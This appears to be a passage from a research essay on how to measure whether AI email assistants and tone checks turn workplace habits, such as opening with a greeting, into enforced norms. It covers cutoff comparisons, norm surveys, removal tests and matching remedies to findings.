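Firms have already run large experiments of this kind for other purposes. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. Access reduced their time on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week, from about 11.7 hours. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. The comparison was imperfect because some workers in the control group obtained Copilot anyway and anyone could have used ChatGPT.

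Time spent in meetings did not change. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can reorganise their inboxes alone, whereas changing how a team holds meetings requires colleagues to agree on new norms. The typical worker in the study had only one close colleague with Copilot. Limiting the tool to a few people keeps the control group unaffected, but there may be too few users to change what anyone expects. Norms have a chance to change when many people have the tool, but they will probably change in the control group too. Assigning whole offices at random would help with both problems, though the firm would need many offices.

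### Cutoffs and exceptions

If the firm switches on its tone check, it can compare writers just below and just above the cutoff, as economists did with borrowers around a credit score of 620. Suppose the check flags every message that scores below 0.5. If writers who score 0.49 are much more likely to add a greeting next time than writers who score 0.51, the flag probably caused the difference.

A missing jump is harder to interpret. If the whole office has started greeting everyone for fear of being flagged, writers on both sides of the cutoff will behave alike even though the tone check has had a large effect. Writers may also learn to score just above 0.5. A cluster of messages there would make the comparison unreliable, but it would be good evidence that people were writing to satisfy the software.

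The share of exceptions that people tolerate is a more useful measure than the number. Before the launch, 300 of every 1,000 messages had no greeting. Suppose managers objected to 9 of them. Among users of the assistant, 120 of every 1,000 messages have no greeting, and managers object to 18. The number of omissions that managers let pass has fallen from 291 to 102, mainly because there are fewer omissions. The share they let pass has fallen from 97% to 85%.

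Even that figure could mislead, because the assistant may have mostly filled in greetings that people had left out by accident. The messages still without a greeting may then be ruder than before, and the managers may be no stricter. The firm could check this by showing managers the same old messages before and after the launch and asking which ones they would object to.

The number of overrides and appeals can show whether a system leaves people any discretion. A low number is ambiguous, though, because staff may agree with the system or may have found that challenging it takes too long.

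### Asking what colleagues expect

Bicchieri (2016) recommends measuring behaviour first and then asking people what they believe about it. To check for both kinds of expectation, and whether people's conformity depends on them, the firm could ask its staff:

- How many of your ten closest colleagues usually write a greeting?
- Should people at this firm write one?
- How many of your colleagues answered yes to the previous question?
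- Would you still write a greeting in a team where hardly anybody did?

The second and third questions follow a method that *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025) calls sequential opinion-matching. Researchers pay participants for accurate guesses about others' answers, which gives them a reason to think about what colleagues believe instead of repeating their own view. If 20% of staff think people should write a greeting, but staff guess that 70% of their colleagues think so, the pressure to conform comes from a mistake. The pressure is still real, but telling everyone the true figure might relieve it.

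Charness and colleagues also describe how the method can go wrong. It can suggest a shared norm where people are indifferent, or miss that a group accepts several practices. Asking what is "fair" may also get a different answer than asking what people "should" do. People may also hide unpopular views. One experiment found only a small, statistically insignificant bias of this kind, but *Measuring Norms* (2024) warns researchers to watch for it when studying sensitive local norms. Fear of retaliation is one possible cause, so an employer would do better to have an outsider run the survey anonymously.

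Another method is to ask people to rate how socially appropriate an action is and pay them if they choose the most common rating. The ratings also show how strongly people agree. However, the scale usually has no neutral option, which is awkward for actions many people may not care about, such as a greeting.

Neither method directly measures the consequences of departing from a practice. ALIGN's *Specific instruments to measure social norms* describes a simpler approach used by the aid organisation CARE, which asked people what would happen to somebody who did not comply. At the firm, people might answer "nothing", "a cool reply" or "my manager would bring it up". The firm could check these answers against its records of complaints and reprimands, since people may expect penalties that nobody imposes.

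### Taking the assistant away

In the last step, the firm removes the assistant, along with any flags. Just before the removal, 12% of users' messages had no greeting. Suppose the share among the same people returns to 25%, while the withheld group stays at 27%. The gap has then shrunk from 15 points to 2, so most of the change depended on the software. If the share stays at 12%, people have kept the practice without the software. The survey and the record of penalties can help to distinguish between the possible explanations for either result.

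| Share with no greeting after removal | What staff say | Penalties for leaving it out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Few think colleagues expect a greeting | Flags, while the tone check was on | Compliance |
| 25% | Few think colleagues expect a greeting | None at any time | The assistant was writing the greetings |
| 12% | They would greet people whatever others did | None | Habit |
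| 12% | They greet because colleagues do and expect it | Cool replies or remarks from colleagues | A new social norm |
| 12% | They greet because managers require it | Reprimands continue | A rule that no longer needs the software |

If people greet one another only because others do, and nobody minds when someone doesn't, the greeting has become a convention rather than a norm. In practice, answers will be mixed, and the firm may find a habit in one department and a norm in another.

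It would help to remove the parts of the system one at a time. For example, switching off the flags while keeping the suggestions would show how much of the change came from the threat of a penalty. Amazon's pause in discipline in 2020 came close to this test.

The firm should also remove the assistant from whole offices. If only one person loses it, their colleagues' messages still open with "Hi Anna", so any norm remains in force. The firm should wait longer than a few weeks, because habits can fade slowly and a norm may hold until enough people notice that others have stopped following it.

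*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a seven-day laboratory experiment on creative tasks, with a follow-up survey 30 days later. When participants lost access to ChatGPT, their creativity fell back, but their work remained more alike. This makes it less likely that similarity always disappears with the software, but it does not show that a norm has formed, since habit could have the same effect. For difficult tasks, lost ability is another possible explanation. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* proposes that people who rely on AI may become worse at producing ideas of their own. Someone who has not drafted a cover letter unaided for three years, for example, might keep to a familiar formula because they can no longer easily think of another.

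### What would count against hardening

The clearest evidence against hardening would be a practice that became more uniform without people becoming less tolerant of departures from it. In the email case, the share of messages with no greeting would fall to 12%, but managers would still accept the old messages they accepted before, and staff would be no more likely to think that colleagues expected a greeting. The assistant would have narrowed the practice without turning it into a norm or a rule.

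Liapis and Panagopoulos propose three signs that wording from a model has become a norm: people correct departures from it, they expect it of one another, and they write it into templates or style guides. They have so far found no systematic evidence of any of them. They would also reject the model as the explanation if the wording changed before people adopted the model, or changed just as much where few people used it.

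Timing can also show that a rule came before the software. If the firm's managers demanded greetings in January and installed the tone check in March to enforce the demand, the software enforces the managers' rule. It may do so more strictly than they would have, but it did not turn a description into a requirement.

### When there is nothing to compare with

Most organisations do not record a practice before they install software that affects it. They can sometimes reconstruct the baseline from old mail, or compare groups that adopted the system at different times. Suppose the share of messages with no greeting falls from 30% to 12% in an office that installs the assistant, and from 40% to 36% in an office without it. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of 14 percentage points. This assumes that the two offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount,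 which is doubtful if the first bought the assistant because clients had complained about curt emails. Organisations can also compare messages written with the assistant to those written while it is banned or out of service.

Suppliers often control the data. Three of the four researchers in the Copilot study worked at Microsoft, whose products supplied the records. The records showed how long people spent on email but not what they wrote, so they could not have revealed a change in greetings. Leaving out the content protects workers' privacy, but somebody else then has to study the wording.

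Browser extensions let outsiders collect some data for themselves. For *Market or Markets?* (2024), the survey company YouGov approached a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and 926 agreed to install an extension that recorded their searches. Those who agreed were slightly more likely than others to trust Google and use it daily, so even a carefully chosen panel can be unrepresentative. An extension could also hide an email assistant's suggestions from randomly chosen users, much as the search experiment rearranged results, but it could not show how managers used the resulting scores.

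If nearly everybody already uses a system, withholding it from a few people reveals little about how a group would behave without it. Researchers can still vary the default, for example by suggesting "Hi" in some offices and "Hello" in others, and see whether the offices' greetings diverge. This would measure the supplier's power to change a convention from now on, but not how much greetings varied before the first assistant was introduced.

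### Matching remedies to findings

A remedy helps only if it addresses the problem the tests found. An appeal does nothing for people who have gradually adopted the same style without being penalised, and a wider choice of greetings will not help staff whose managers still count flags.

| Finding | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The system reports more violations than people do | Train it on judgments of whether someone broke the rule | Tested on older classifiers, which then made fewer false reports |
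| Variety falls although nobody faces a penalty | Offer several defaults | Partly tested, in simulations and creative tasks |
| Exceptions become rarer | Let staff override the system | Some workplace records, but no controlled comparison |
| People face penalties they do not deserve | Let them appeal to someone who can reverse the decision | Reversal rates, which do not measure flexibility |
| A cutoff remains after the reason for it has gone | Give it an expiry date | Apparently untested |

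The case for better labels is the strongest because it rests on a controlled experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, but nobody has yet shown that better labels make a deployed filter more tolerant.

The simulations of personalised assistants and the experiment with more varied AI agents suggest that several defaults can preserve variety if they really differ. Buying from several suppliers may not ensure that they do. The Decoder reports on research led by Liwei Jiang in which models from different companies gave very similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes in identical words. Making a model's output more random is a poor substitute because the answers soon turn into nonsense, as they did in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. An assistant that offered three deliberately chosen greetings, or no greeting until the user began typing,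 would avoid that problem.

Overrides and appeals both depend on the people who operate them, as the differences between Amazon's managers showed. A firm could test an override by giving it to a random half of its managers and comparing how many harmless departures led to a penalty in each half. It would have to ensure that managers did not suffer for using the override, or they might not use it. To test appeals, it could ask independent reviewers to judge a random sample of all penalties, including uncontested ones.

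Putting an expiry date on a cutoff would force an organisation to decide again whether it needs it. The nearest example is Fannie Mae's removal of its minimum credit score of 620, though that was a one-off decision rather than a scheduled review. A review also needs evidence about the cases the cutoff keeps out. If the tone check blocked every message without a greeting, the firm could let through a random one in fifty and ask the recipients whether they minded.
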